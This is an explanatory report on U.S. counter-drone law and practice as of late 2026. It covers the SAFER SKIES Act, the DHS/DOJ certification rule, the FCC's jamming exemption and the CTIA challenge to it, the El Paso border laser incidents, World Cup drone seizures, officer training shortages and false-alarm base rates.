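The counterargument is mostly right that jammers are hard to use for new tasks, but mission creep can also mean using a tool against new targets. Officers allowed to stop a drone that threatens a stadium could start stopping drones that are merely annoying or that are filming them. That risk depends largely on how strictly officers apply the credible-threat test. New York already plans to use its counter-drone teams in investigations, which would widen their role.

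Interceptor drones fall between the two kinds of equipment. An interceptor that tows away a netted drone has few other uses, but one built to ram drones could also strike a person. EFF's proposed ban on harming people would let police ram another drone, but its proposed ban on buying armed machines might stop them from buying a ramming drone, depending on how a city defined "armed".

Cell-site simulators are a closer precedent for drone sensors than SWAT teams are. Both devices work by radio, collect signals from everyone in range and can lead police to a person, without the noise and broken doors that make people complain about raids. The comparison is limited because a drone sensor finds only people flying drones, while almost everyone carries a phone.

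Police who fly their own drones have another reason to keep sensors running, because a pilot at a desk needs to know what else is in the air. Police in Campbell, California, use radar and cameras for this so that one pilot can fly day and night, EFF reports. In Irving, Texas, a department whose drones often reach calls before officers do is also buying tools to detect threats in the air, according to Police1. A radar that a city bought for a few match days could thus become part of its daily response to emergency calls. That would be a sensible use of public money, but it would also keep the radar on all year.

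Counter-drone law limits what agencies may do with the communications they intercept, and those limits were in place before most departments owned the equipment. Baltimore's police, by contrast, had used cell-site simulators for almost a decade before an appeals court required them to get a warrant.

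## Who may legally detect or bring down a drone in the United States?

Anyone in the United States may watch a drone, photograph it and call the police, but federal law bars almost everyone, including most police officers, from jamming it, taking it over or knocking it down. Congress has exempted only a few federal departments and, more recently, trained state and local officers.

The prohibition is broad mainly because a drone counts as an aircraft. Lee explains in *Federal Limits On Counter-Drone Options Need Updating* that the laws protecting conventional aircraft also protect drones, so shooting down a hobbyist's quadcopter can fall under the same statute as damaging an airliner. Other laws protect the drone's radio link, its onboard computer and the satellites that guide it. The table matches each law to the methods it covers and shows whether the SAFER SKIES Act expressly lifts it for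 trained police.

| Law | What it forbids | Methods it can cover | Lifted for trained police? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft Sabotage Act | Damaging, destroying or disabling an aircraft | Nets, guns, lasers, microwaves, ramming, jamming that makes a drone fall | Yes |
| Aircraft Piracy Act | Seizing or controlling an aircraft with "wrongful intent" | Protocol takeover, false satellite signals | Yes |
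| Wiretap Act | Intercepting the content of communications | Sensors that decode a drone's video or commands | Yes |
| Pen-Trap Statute | Collecting data about communications, such as the numbers a phone dials | Sensors that record a drone's identifying signals | Yes |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Breaking into a computer | Protocol takeover | Yes |
| Satellite interference law | Interfering with satellite operations | Jamming satellite signals or sending false ones | Yes |
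| Communications Act, section 333 | Wilfully interfering with authorized radio communications | Jamming | No |

Some of these prohibitions are less certain than others. An officer who took over a drone to protect a crowd could argue that the piracy law does not apply because the intent was not wrongful. But if a police department relied on that argument and a court disagreed, its officers could go to prison.

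The law was least clear on detection. In August 2020 four federal agencies warned in the Department of Justice's *Advisory on the Application of Federal Laws to the Acquisition and Use* that Congress had authorized only the Defense, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security departments to counter drones. They also said that police who used radio sensors might be breaking surveillance laws, but did not settle the question. A 2026 blog post by the law firm Fox Rothschild, *counter drone technology coming to your town*, calls this analysis "cursory and flawed" and complains that the department left police uncertain about the law for years.

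### The exceptions Congress made

The Preventing Emerging Threats Act of 2018 let the Justice and Homeland Security departments detect, disable, seize or destroy drones that threatened particular facilities and assets. The Attorney General's April 2020 guidance required seven Justice Department agencies to coordinate with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and seek the Deputy Attorney General's approval before acting, according to a law firm's note, *Attorney General Releases Counter-Drone Guidance For Select Federal Security Agencies*.

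In June 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on control of American airspace. It told the two departments to let their grants pay for detection equipment and called for an update of the 2020 advisory. Autonomy Global's *Will Trump EO on Counter-UAS Unleash Constitutional Wrath?* reports that it also told the FAA to give police automatic access to the personal information behind Remote ID broadcasts. But a president cannot repeal a criminal statute by order, and this order gave police no new power to stop a drone.

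The SAFER SKIES Act, which became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence legislation, allows trained state and local officers to detect a drone, warn its operator, disrupt or take over its controls, confiscate it, and use reasonable force to disable or destroy it. They may do so only against a credible threat to people, facilities, assets, large public events, critical infrastructure or prisons. These powers expire on 31 December 2031 unless Congress renews them.

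The Act also widened federal powers, which had been limited to protecting designated facilities or assets. The Congressional Research Service explains that federal agents may now also act when necessary to "enforce the law" or "protect the public". Read literally, the wording lets a federal agent take down a drone that threatens nobody if enforcing the law requires it, whereas a city officer always needs a credible threat.

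Congress required local police to be trained even to detect drones, but the government was slow to provide the training. The acting Attorney General acknowledged the delays in a Department of Justice memo, *Charging Policy Concerning Defensive Actions Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026), issued on 12 June 2026, the day after the World Cup began. The memo told federal prosecutors not to bring wiretap or call-data charges against untrained officers who detected drones before 1 December 2026, if their conduct would have been lawful with training. It did not protect anyone who jammed a drone. It also acknowledged that the complexity of the surveillance laws "may have often deterred actions that were fully lawful".

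### How police qualify under the July 2026 rule

The Act left most of the conditions to regulation. DHS and DOJ (2026) set them out in the July 2026 rule, with identical text in each department's regulations. The rule is an interim final rule, so it has legal force while the departments consider changes.

Officers can earn two certificates. The FBI's training portal automatically issues the Detection and Warning Certification to officers who take a free online course and pass a test. The certification lets them operate sensors whose use would otherwise break surveillance laws, warn a drone's operator and confiscate a drone that is no longer flying.

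An officer who wants to stop drones in flight also needs the Mitigation Certification, which requires passing the FBI's residential course and showing proficiency in every technology the course covers. The certificate is valid only for those technologies, and to use it the officer must also hold the FAA's remote pilot certificate. Prison staff can take a shorter course that qualifies them to act only at prisons. The FBI may let other federal training centres teach the main course, which could ease the shortage of places, but only the FBI issues the certificates.

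The department must also qualify, by adopting a written policy, having a lawyer review it and confirming each year through a federal portal that the policy is in place. The FBI does not approve the policy in advance but can audit it later. The department must also name a senior official to approve operations, who may not operate the mitigation equipment in any operation they approved.

Police may use only counter-drone equipment that the federal government has listed. Six federal bodies, including the Pentagon and the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates radio, jointly keep two lists. The Authorized Technologies List names categories of equipment. The Authorized Systems List names particular products by make, model and hardware version after federal officials have assessed them. Until the second list includes a product in a category, police may use any product in that category,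 even one that federal officials have not assessed, as long as the operator holds the right certificate and the manufacturer or vendor has trained the operator on it.

Private companies may maintain the equipment and help with training, but they may not operate a mitigation system, judge whether a drone is a threat or carry out the response. The rule forbids "turnkey" arrangements in which a company runs the system while the police nominally hold the authority. Employees of private prisons may be able to qualify, however. According to the FCC's *Counter-UAS Spectrum Authority for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement* (2026), the Act's definition of a correctional agency includes a private party that runs a prison under contract with a state or local law enforcement agency.

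Small departments do not need their own program. A qualified agency can protect a neighbour's event under a written agreement but remains responsible for following the rule. Local officers can also keep working on FBI task forces as temporary federal officers, to whom the rule does not apply.

### When an officer may act

A drone is a credible threat if a reasonable person with the officer's training, knowing what the officer knew, would conclude that it posed "an articulable risk" to people or a protected place. In other words, the officer must be able to explain the danger. The rule lists signs that can support this conclusion:

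- intelligence about a planned attack;
- flight in restricted airspace, or in breach of other FAA rules;
- an approach towards the protected place, evasive movements or failure to respond to warnings;
- an unusual attachment or modification that suggests it could do harm or deliver contraband;
- unlawful surveillance of the site;
- repeated incursions at the same location.

Before acting against a drone in flight, officers need a current sign that this particular drone is dangerous. One sign can be enough if it is strong. Past incursions can add weight to a current sign but cannot replace it. Officers may not treat activity protected by the First Amendment as a sign of danger.

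This test is easy to meet. A tourist filming a match from restricted airspace shows one of the listed signs, and a second if the drone drifts towards the stands. The officer does not have to believe that the tourist means any harm. The argument for a low bar is that nobody can establish a stranger's intentions in the roughly 90 seconds that officials at the World Cup expected to have. Autonomy makes the test even easier to meet, because a drone on a preset route with no radio link cannot respond to a warning.

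The proportionality requirement gives the tourist more protection. Officers must use the least disruptive method that will work, and should warn the pilot first if they have the time and equipment. Before doing anything that might bring the drone down, they must weigh the threat against the risks of falling debris, disrupted communications and harm to other aircraft. They may not stop the drone if doing so would endanger the public more than leaving it alone. An officer who can walk over and ask the pilot to land should generally do that.

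A police chief may order a certified operator to hold back, but may not order the operator to act if the operator has concluded that the drone is not a credible threat or that the response would be disproportionate. The department may not punish an operator for refusing in good faith. This departs from the usual chain of command and leaves the final judgement to the person best trained to make it. Some pressure may remain, since a chief can still choose a more compliant operator for the next match.

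The certified operator must also carry out the action personally, and supervising an uncertified colleague is not enough. This appears to rule out a system that launches a net by itself. If future attacks leave too little time for a person to decide, the departments would have to relax this condition or accept that some drones will get through.

Police may not use these powers solely to gather evidence, although they may use evidence they come across while protecting people. The New York police planned to use their counter-drone teams in investigations, but they could not take over a drone merely to build a case against its owner. A department's plan for an operation normally lasts up to 30 days, or up to a year at fixed sites such as prisons and at venues that need regular cover, and the department can renew it.

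### A football match, deadline by deadline

Suppose a city police force wants to protect a football match on Saturday 14 November 2026. The force has met all the conditions above and owns a protocol takeover system from the approved list, which it will operate from noon. No federal counter-drone team is coming.

| When | Deadline | What the police must do |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 15 October | 30 days before | Send a notice through the federal portal giving the dates, location, equipment, radio details and airspace |
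| Saturday 7 November | 7 days before | Submit the operations plan, signed by the approving official and certified by a lawyer |
| Saturday 14 November, 3:27 p.m. | 5 minutes after activating the system at 3:22 p.m. | Tell the FAA's contact point what they are doing, where and since when |
| Monday 16 November, 3:22 p.m. | 48 hours after taking over the drone | Report the threat, the equipment and the effects to the FBI and Homeland Security |

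At 3:20 on match day, the sensors show a drone crossing the car park towards the main stand. The operator checks that it is not a known authorized aircraft, such as the broadcaster's camera drone. Flight restrictions are in force and the drone is still approaching, so the operator judges it a credible threat. No warning gets through in time. The operator chooses takeover because it is less disruptive than jamming, and lands the drone on an empty practice pitch while other officers go to find the pilot. Afterwards, the police contact the FAA again.

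If a play-off means the match is scheduled only ten days in advance, the police give notice as early as they can and explain the delay. They must report within 48 hours of the end of the operation even if no drone appears. If the counter-drone system disrupts somebody else's equipment or injures anyone, they must tell the FBI and Homeland Security immediately.

When a drone poses an imminent risk to human life and there is no time to give notice, an emergency exception lets a qualified agency act first and send the notices as soon as it can, within two hours at most. Repeated use of the exception can lead to a federal review, suspension and fines. The exception does not cover a department without an operator certified in mitigation. Its officers can clear the crowd, look for the pilot or call for federal help, but they may not interfere with the drone in flight, even to save lives.

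The FBI and Homeland Security check the match plan for clashes with federal operations, but police do not need their approval and may go ahead even if neither replies. The FAA can still restrict flights around the stadium, the FCC must authorize any equipment that transmits, and the Justice Department can order a change or postponement if it cannot otherwise resolve a clash. If a federal team works at the same match, it leads, and local police who refuse to coordinate with it may not operate there.

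Requiring approval could have recreated the bottleneck that left most venues without federal protection. But without it, only the police department's own lawyer and senior official judge beforehand whether the plan is sensible. Under the 2020 guidance, Justice Department agents needed a senior official's permission to do what a city police force can now do after giving notice.

### What happens when police break the rule

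The Attorney General must audit agencies periodically. Officials can fine an agency or an officer up to $100,000 per violation, but only for knowingly acting without the required federal coordination, which includes the advance notice, the call to the FAA and the 48-hour report. They will not fine an agency for its first failure to report or notify if it acted in good faith and reported the failure itself.

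A police force that brought down a harmless drone would therefore not face one of these fines for poor judgement, but it could be fined for failing to tell the FAA. For other violations, the FBI can suspend an officer's certificate or an agency's authority to operate. It must normally give its reasons in writing, and the officer or agency can ask a Justice Department official who had no part in the decision to review it.

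An officer who breaks the rule does not automatically lose the Act's protection from criminal law. Under the rule, the Attorney General decides, in consultation with other officials, whether a violation removes that protection. The rule gives drone owners no new right to sue.

Twice a year, agencies must also report how many requests for protection they received from airports and owners of critical infrastructure, and how many they could not meet. The FBI will use these figures to advise Congress on whether such owners should have their own counter-drone powers. For now, a power company can attach a net to its building, because pilots have a duty to avoid it. Its guards may not throw a net over a passing drone, and even a police officer needs the Mitigation Certification to catch one in the air by hand.

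The departments accepted comments on the rule until 4 September 2026 and asked, among other things, whether certificates should expire, since the interim version sets no fixed term. On 3 December, *DOJ greenlights drone-detection tactics for law enforcement* (Wilkinson, 2026) still listed accreditation, written policies and a scarce place at the FBI's school, all conditions of the interim rule, among the things police need before they can stop a drone.

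### Did Congress allow police to jam?

A police force that follows the whole rule can still face a legal problem if it uses a jammer. Under section 333 of the Communications Act, "no person" may wilfully interfere with authorized radio communications. The FCC had long applied this ban to local police, and warned them in a 2014 notice that they were not exempt. Congress did not include section 333 among the laws that the SAFER SKIES Act lets trained officers set aside.

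On 2 July 2026, a day after the departments released their rule, FCC staff took four steps to close the gap. The FCC's *Supporting State, Local, and Tribal Efforts to Counter Drone Threats* summarises them:

- Manufacturers may import listed counter-drone equipment and sell it to police without the usual equipment authorization.
- Qualified police may transmit with listed equipment anywhere in the country for 180 days, until late December 2026.
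- Companies with an experimental licence may test jammers on drones that they control themselves.
- Trained police who jam a drone under the SAFER SKIES Act do not violate section 333.

The temporary permission covers only products on the Authorized Systems List. Police therefore cannot use an unlisted jammer under it, even where the July 2026 rule would let them choose any product in a category. When the permission expires, police will need the FCC to extend or replace it.

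The FCC's *Application of Section 333 of the Communications Act to Development or Operations* (2026) explains the reasoning behind the last of the four steps. Courts presume that the word "person" in a federal statute does not include the federal government, so section 333 does not bind federal agencies. Under Supreme Court decisions about government contractors, someone acting for the government within validly granted authority can share its immunity, which lawyers call derivative immunity. The FCC concluded that local police qualify because the federal government trains them, approves their equipment, receives their reports and can suspend their powers.

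CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, asked the FCC in August to reconsider all four actions, according to *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. CTIA mainly argues that the FCC cannot create an exemption that Congress declined to give. It also argues that only agents of the federal government can have derivative immunity, whereas the July 2026 rule treats local police as acting independently.

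The text of the rule partly supports CTIA. Under it, local police working alongside a federal team act under their own "certified authority", and federal officials do not approve their operations. This lets a city protect a match without waiting for federal approval, but it also makes it harder to argue that the city is acting on the federal government's behalf.

The FCC could also have argued that the SAFER SKIES Act implicitly repealed part of section 333. The Act expressly lets trained officers disrupt a drone by "interfering" with the radio communications that control it, and nobody could lawfully use that power if section 333 still forbade it. Courts are reluctant to find that one statute has repealed part of another without saying so, but they do when the two cannot both apply. This seems a better defence of police jamming than derivative immunity, because it rests on what Congress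 wrote about drones. The FCC left the question open, since its other reasoning had already produced the result it wanted.

Even if the FCC is right about the law, CTIA's concern about disruption to lawful communications remains. CTIA wants the FCC to start with a monitored pilot program, spell out protections against interference, and require police to notify, coordinate with or get approval from the affected licence holders before using a jammer. The July 2026 rule requires a federal assessment of possible interference before a transmitting product joins the Authorized Systems List. But CTIA objects that the standards for that assessment are unspecified, so the companies whose networks are at risk cannot tell how much protection they have.

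The petitions were still pending when Davis Wright Tremaine updated its summary on 18 August, with final replies due on 29 September. If the FCC or a court accepts CTIA's argument, police could lose the legal basis for jamming but keep their other powers. That would affect departments that rely on nets less than those that spent their grants on jammers, because nets don't interfere with radio signals.

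### The November 2026 opinion on detection

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, addressed the question about drone detection that the 2020 advisory had left open. Its opinion of 24 November 2026 covers the Wiretap Act and the Pen-Trap Statute and discusses each kind of sensor in turn, according to IANS's *US Justice Department clarifies police powers in detecting drones* (2026).

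Microphones, cameras, heat sensors and radar generally violate neither the Wiretap Act nor the Pen-Trap Statute, because they detect the drone itself and do not intercept its communications. Radio sensors are harder to classify. The opinion concludes that they generally fall outside the Pen-Trap Statute as long as nobody attaches them to a telephone line or other communications facility. Under the Wiretap Act, police may also generally monitor which radio frequencies are in use and receive Remote ID broadcasts, which are meant for the public.

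Equipment that reads other signals between a drone and its operator needs to be assessed case by case. Using a sensor that captures the drone's video, for example, can violate the Wiretap Act unless an exception applies. Police therefore need to know what a product does with the signals it receives, not just that a salesperson calls it "passive".

The opinion also affects when the July 2026 rule applies, because the rule covers only detection that would be illegal without the SAFER SKIES Act. If receiving Remote ID broadcasts was lawful all along, a department that only receives them needs no certificate, approved equipment or operations plan, and the rule's limits on keeping data do not apply. The opinion makes cheap sensors easier to adopt and leaves more of their use outside federal oversight.

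Departments that rely on the opinion alone risk violating state eavesdropping laws, which the opinion does not interpret and warns may still apply. The SAFER SKIES Act protects officers who follow the rule from state law as well as from the listed federal laws. An untrained officer who is safe from federal charges could therefore still face state charges for using a radio sensor, while a trained colleague using the same sensor under the Act would be safe from both. Courts may also disagree with the opinion, because it binds only the executive branch.

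Charles Werner, who directs the nonprofit DroneResponders, told Wilkinson that local police had struggled to make a case for funding without data on what was flying over their cities. Wider detection would give them that data, but it would also show them many more drones that they have no authority to stop.

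## What happened when counter-drone tools were used inside the United States?

Federal agencies could bring down drones years before local police could, so they have supplied most of the evidence on how counter-drone tools perform in the United States. On the Mexican border in February 2026, federal personnel fired a laser at what was probably a party balloon, and soldiers then shot down another agency's drone. At the football World Cup that June and July, by contrast, federal teams and local police seized more than 700 drones with no publicly known accident.

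### Two laser shots in Texas

The Pentagon lent Customs and Border Protection (CBP) a high-energy laser to use against the drones that Mexican cartels fly over the border. The FAA wanted to be sure the beam would not endanger airliners, and the two sides had planned to meet about it later in February. The Pentagon wanted to go ahead without waiting, according to people familiar with the dispute cited in *Pete Hegseth's plan to test anti-cartel lasers* (Kim, Finley and colleagues, 2026).

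Late on 10 February the FAA announced that it was closing the airspace over El Paso, a Texas city of nearly 700,000 people, for ten days. It lifted the order after about eight hours, when the White House intervened. By then airlines had cancelled 14 flights. NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026) reports that medical evacuation flights had to divert to Las Cruces, New Mexico, about 45 miles away. The mayor said that nobody had consulted the city, its airport or its hospitals.

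Officials and reporters have given conflicting accounts of what the laser was fired at:

- Sean Duffy, the Transportation Secretary, said that a cartel drone had entered American airspace and that the government had neutralised the threat. Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso in Congress, said that members of Congress had heard something different.
- An unnamed official told NPR that CBP had shot down a suspected cartel drone, which now appeared to have been a mylar party balloon. In April, DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026) also described the object as mylar balloons.
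- The shot "did not hit a target", according to Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026). That could be consistent with hitting a balloon if "target" meant a drone, but the article does not explain.

The reports agree that CBP fired a borrowed military laser near Fort Bliss, an army base beside El Paso, without coordinating with the FAA, and that the FAA closed the airspace because its safety review was incomplete. Shepardson (2026) confirmed the reason for the closure nine months later in *US vows to speed up deployment of counter-drone systems to address threats*. The laser's target was most likely the balloon, though the public evidence for this comes largely from unnamed officials.

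On 26 February members of Congress disclosed that soldiers had used a laser to shoot down a CBP drone near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles southeast of El Paso. In a joint statement, the FAA, CBP and the Pentagon called the drone "seemingly threatening" and said it had been flying in military airspace, far from populated areas. DefenseScoop reported that CBP had launched it without telling the military task force on the border. The FAA closed more airspace, but this time no commercial flights were affected.

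Better sensors might have prevented the balloon shot, but they would not have saved the CBP drone, because a sharper camera would only have confirmed that it was a drone. The soldiers needed to know what other agencies were flying. The military must formally notify the FAA when it acts against a drone, but agencies do not learn about each other's flights through that requirement.

Duffy said the FAA had been right to close the El Paso airspace and denied that poor communication had caused the trouble. But Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible for aviation, said coordination "fell far below what should have happened". Senator Tammy Duckworth, a Democrat, called for an independent investigation. No such investigation is publicly known to have published findings.

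### What the government changed afterwards

On 7 and 8 March officials from several agencies tested the army's version of the laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. They fired it for several seconds at the fuselage of a retired Boeing 767, at the laser's maximum effective range, and defence officials said the airframe was undamaged. They also flew aircraft behind simulated targets to check that the laser would not fire. At one point it shut itself off unexpectedly, and the testers found that it had detected the signal of an unrelated aircraft flying to Albuquerque.

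On 10 April the FAA (2026) announced a safety agreement with the Pentagon and said that the lasers "do not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft". Neither agency released the agreement's text. The tests are good evidence that the laser will not bring down an airliner, which was the FAA's concern. They offer less reassurance about the February mistake, when the laser's operators misjudged what they were shooting at, because a balloon emits no aircraft signal that would trigger the shut-off.

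The military resumed firing in the summer. In late August it shot down three cartel drones in the Rio Grande Valley, according to Stone's *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border* (2026). CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75%* (2026) reports that by early September the military had shot down 11 drones in less than two weeks, and that military officials said drone activity had fallen by 75 percent.

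The reported fall of three-quarters may be unreliable because it comes from the laser's operators and covers a very short period. The Pentagon counts more than 1,000 drone incursions a month along the whole border, so destroying 11 drones cannot by itself account for a fall that large unless the laser covered only a small stretch. The laser may have frightened smugglers off, which would be a success, or they may have waited or moved to another part of the border. Comparing incursions before and after the laser's use cannot show which of these happened. Early studies of surplus military equipment had the same problem.

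The FAA has since made it easier to tell which border drones are suspect. In October it barred unauthorized drones along the entire Mexican border, up to 400 feet above the ground and one nautical mile inland. *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026) describes an agreement on testing and deploying counter-drone equipment that five departments signed on 9 November. The FAA will review each proposed system quickly, and it may restrict airspace if it thinks other precautions are insufficient. An FAA official told Shepardson that the agency could clear familiar systems within 24 hours and had already approved more than 1,000 deployments. The departments did not publish this agreement either, so outsiders cannot tell whether it requires agencies to share their own flight plans, a step that would have saved the CBP drone.

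### The World Cup

The FBI counted nearly 1,700 unauthorized drones during the tournament. Mike Torphy, the agent who leads the bureau's counter-drone training, said in FedScoop's *FBI counter-drone training isn’t keeping pace with demand* that the authorities seized 700 of them and took more than 400 mitigation actions. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, said "we took down over 700 drones", but Torphy's figures suggest that counter-drone equipment forced down fewer.

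The FBI has not said how many drones its teams captured electronically and how many they seized by finding the pilot. As a rough estimate from Torphy's totals, if each of about 400 mitigation actions led to one seized drone, officers must have obtained the other 300 another way, usually by approaching the pilot. The number seized in other ways is probably higher, because a jammed drone may fly home. Roughly 1,000 detected drones were never seized. Some pilots presumably landed or left when warned, and sensors may have counted some drones twice.

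In Dallas, local police were usually the first to spot a drone, according to FedScoop's *Drones in Dallas* (2026). They had nine drones of their own, eight docked at fire stations, and used them to help the FBI find the pilot. FBI agents then spoke to the pilot, judged the motive and decided what to do. The Federal Air Marshal Service, whose officers normally guard airliners, helped seize drones because local police had no authority to do so. Officers in Dallas had seized more than 90 drones by the end of the semi-final. Pilots often did not know about the flight restrictions.

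DroneXL's *FBI Counter-Drone Force For World Cup 2026 Will Run Just 60 Officers* (2026) reported before the tournament that only about 60 state and local officers, or five or six for each host city, could help to stop drones. They were sworn in as temporary federal officers and could use only electronic methods. The FBI commanded counter-drone operations in Los Angeles, Miami and New York, and Homeland Security agencies commanded them in the other eight cities. Police in Arlington, where the Dallas matches took place, had one trained operator and were not equipped to stop drones on their own. Police in Kansas City used their own sensors and radio guns alongside FBI teams.

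Nobody is publicly known to have attacked a match with a drone, and FedScoop reported no major security event in any host city. CSIS reports that an Iran-linked group claimed to have broken into the FBI's counter-drone feeds, but a cybersecurity company found that the group's evidence was marketing footage from 2024. The one alleged drone plot of that summer targeted a White House event rather than the tournament, and police stopped it through arrests.

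There appear to have been few prosecutions compared with seizures. In Dallas the FBI charged at least one person, who could face up to three years in prison, and Kansas City authorities issued at least a handful of citations early in the tournament. A national total of prosecutions may exist, but the U.S. Department of Transportation's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates Successful Counter-Drone Efforts* (2026), gives only the number of seizures.

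The announcement also mentions no injuries, crashes or disrupted radio systems. That is encouraging but weak evidence that there were none, since the announcement was meant to celebrate the operation. A brief loss of signal on a broadcaster's microphone or a paramedic's radio might never have reached the press. An independent review of the roughly 400 mitigation actions would be more useful than any of the totals published so far, because it could establish how often a drone fell, flew off or landed where the operator intended.

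### Why the results differed

The World Cup teams had spent more than a year preparing, and the FAA issued nearly 250 temporary flight restrictions covering stadiums, fan festivals, hotels and training grounds. Almost any drone in those zones was breaking the rules, so officers had fewer lawful flights to rule out. Each city also had a designated federal agency in command. In El Paso, by contrast, the FAA closed the airspace as an emergency response to the laser, and near Fort Hancock two federal agencies were operating in the same airspace without telling each other.

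The choice of equipment also affected how much harm a mistake could do. An officer who takes over a tourist's drone and lands it can return it the next day, but a laser operator who misidentifies a drone destroys it, and the beam continues past the target. World Cup teams could also find pilots and ask what they were doing, which is hardly possible when the pilot may be in Mexico.

The comparison has limits. The border laser attracted attention because it went wrong, while the World Cup results came from the people who ran the operation. The tournament also had 5,000 FBI agents, which no city could match on an ordinary weekend. Careless hobbyists are an easy test, and neither case shows how American teams would perform against a drone built to evade them.

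The cases do show that trained people with federal backing can misidentify a target, and that a local police force faces the same coordination problem on a larger scale. City police, the fire service, television crews and neighbouring forces may all be flying drones at once, so the officer with the jammer needs a current list of them.

### Have local police used the new power?

No state or local force is publicly known to have brought down a drone on its own authority since the July 2026 rule took effect. Walsh (2026) reported in *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement* that in mid-October states were still preparing to use the powers.

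Unreported cases are possible because the FBI does not have to publish the reports that police send it after each mitigation. Federal use can also remain unknown to the public. The press did not report until October 2026 that the Secret Service had jammed a drone at an Army–Navy football game in Baltimore that President Trump attended (Chingarande, 2026, *Secret Service Jammed Drone During Army-Navy Game in Baltimore*). Agencies must also file reports twice a year on all their counter-drone operations, and the Justice Department must report to Congress on how state and local agencies use the powers. Those reports may give the public its first reliable count.

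### Too few trained officers

The power has gone largely unused partly because so few officers may exercise it. The FBI's school in Alabama graduated its first class of about 12 officers in late 2025, according to Lawfare, and had trained 61 state and local officers by 1 July 2026, adding about seven a month. The federal teams that local officers are meant to relieve are just as stretched, and have met only about one in 1,570 requests for help since 2018.

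Torphy said after the tournament that the FBI expected to train 250 more mitigation officers by the end of the next fiscal year. Charles Werner of DroneResponders pointed out that this would not provide even one for each of the country's roughly 340 metropolitan cities. Several departments that had sent only one officer to the school told Werner that they needed 16 hours of cover but could manage only six, because that officer had other duties. If a department needs four operators to allow for shifts, leave and illness, 250 graduates would staff about 62 departments.

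On 6 October governors of 29 states, from both parties, asked the Justice Department, the Pentagon and the FBI for more training. Josh Stein of North Carolina and Henry McMaster of South Carolina led the effort. The governors made three requests:

- more places at the FBI's school, along with regional courses that would cut travel costs and the time officers spend away from their departments;
- a separate course for prison staff, covering legal powers, evidence and safe responses to drones that deliver contraband;
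- wider access for members of the National Guard, the state-based military reserve, who often help to protect large events.

Stein has also recommended a national counter-drone coordination office and $500 million in federal support (Cedrone, 2026, *Governors Seek Expanded Training To Respond To Drone Threats*).

Businesses also want more training. In *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice* (Crenshaw and Roberti, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce called the single school an unnecessary bottleneck. It asked the government to open more sites, or at least publish a plan for meeting demand. The July 2026 rule already allows for other sites, so the government could open them without a new law.

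Training more people does not guarantee that they will be good at the job. Matt Whitehead, a counterterrorism official on the White House National Security Council, compared counter-drone teams to bomb squads, which are expensive and need constant practice. An officer who completes a two-week course and then meets one suspicious drone a year will lose the skill. That is an argument for regional teams that cover many events instead of one or two operators in every department. But regional teams would take longer to arrive, and Whitehead said officials did not yet know whether the bomb squad was the right model.

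### Why most alarms will be false

Suppose that police around the country assess 10,000 drones near protected places in a year, and that 10 of them are hostile. That rate, one in 1,000, is an assumption, but the World Cup does not rule it out. Even if none of the 1,700 drones there was hostile, the true rate could be as high as about one in 570. (Statisticians use a rule of thumb here: if something has not happened in *n* tries, its rate is probably below 3/*n*.)

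Suppose also that the sensors and the officers reading them are good, flagging 9 of every 10 hostile drones and wrongly flagging only 1 in 100 harmless ones. They will then raise about 109 alarms, 9 for hostile drones and 100 for harmless ones. Only about 8 percent of the alarms are real, and one hostile drone goes unnoticed.

The detector has not failed. There are 999 times as many harmless drones as hostile ones, so even a small error rate among them produces more alarms than all the attackers together. The result depends heavily on how common attackers are:

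| Hostile drones among 10,000 | Hostile drones flagged | Harmless drones flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.9 on average | 100 | 0.9% |

An alarm is more likely to be right near the border, where smugglers fly drones almost daily, than at a football match. Better equipment helps less than one might expect. If 10 hostile drones flew among 10,000 harmless ones, a detector that caught all 10 and wrongly flagged only 1 harmless drone in 1,000 would still raise about as many false alarms as correct ones.

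A separate check helps much more. If an officer with a camera reviews the 109 alarms and is as accurate as the first detector, about 8 hostile drones and 1 harmless one remain, so nearly nine in ten alarms are real. However, two of the ten attackers now get through instead of one. This also assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If whatever fooled the sensors also fools the officer half the time, 50 harmless drones remain and only 14 percent of the alarms are real. Talking to the pilot, as World Cup teams routinely did, is a better check than looking at the same object again.

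Flying in restricted airspace is one sign of a credible threat, but nearly every drone at the World Cup was doing so, so that sign could not by itself distinguish an attacker from a tourist. Relying on it would mean acting against almost every drone, and the share flown by attackers would be no higher than among unauthorized drones in general.

Officers should sometimes act on an alarm even when most alarms are false. Suppose 8 percent of alarms are real. Acting on one is then worthwhile if the attack it might prevent would do at least 12 times as much harm as the action itself. Landing a drone on an empty practice pitch easily passes that test because it harms almost nobody. Destroying a drone above a packed stand could injure the people below, and officers who did so at every alarm would destroy about 11 harmless drones for each hostile one. That might be justified against a bomb that could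 kill dozens of people, but not against a drone that is probably carrying a camera.

A rule that lets officers destroy drones therefore needs to require stronger evidence for destroying a drone than for taking control of it, unless the ground below is clear. The July 2026 rule moves in this direction by requiring officers to weigh the threat against the danger of falling debris, but it uses the same credible-threat test for every method.

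Such a standard is harder to meet when drones are autonomous. If a drone has no radio link, officers cannot take it over, which is the gentlest response, or talk to its pilot, which is the most reliable check.

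## What do counter-drone powers put at risk for privacy and free speech?

Nearly all the drones that police detect are harmless, so most of the people whose data a counter-drone system collects pose no threat. Radio sensors have a range of up to 2.5 miles, according to the Congressional Budget Office, so a single sensor can cover almost 20 square miles. At a stadium, it could pick up drones flown by a hobbyist in a distant park, a roof surveyor and a news photographer, along with the one heading for the stands.

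### What the sensors collect

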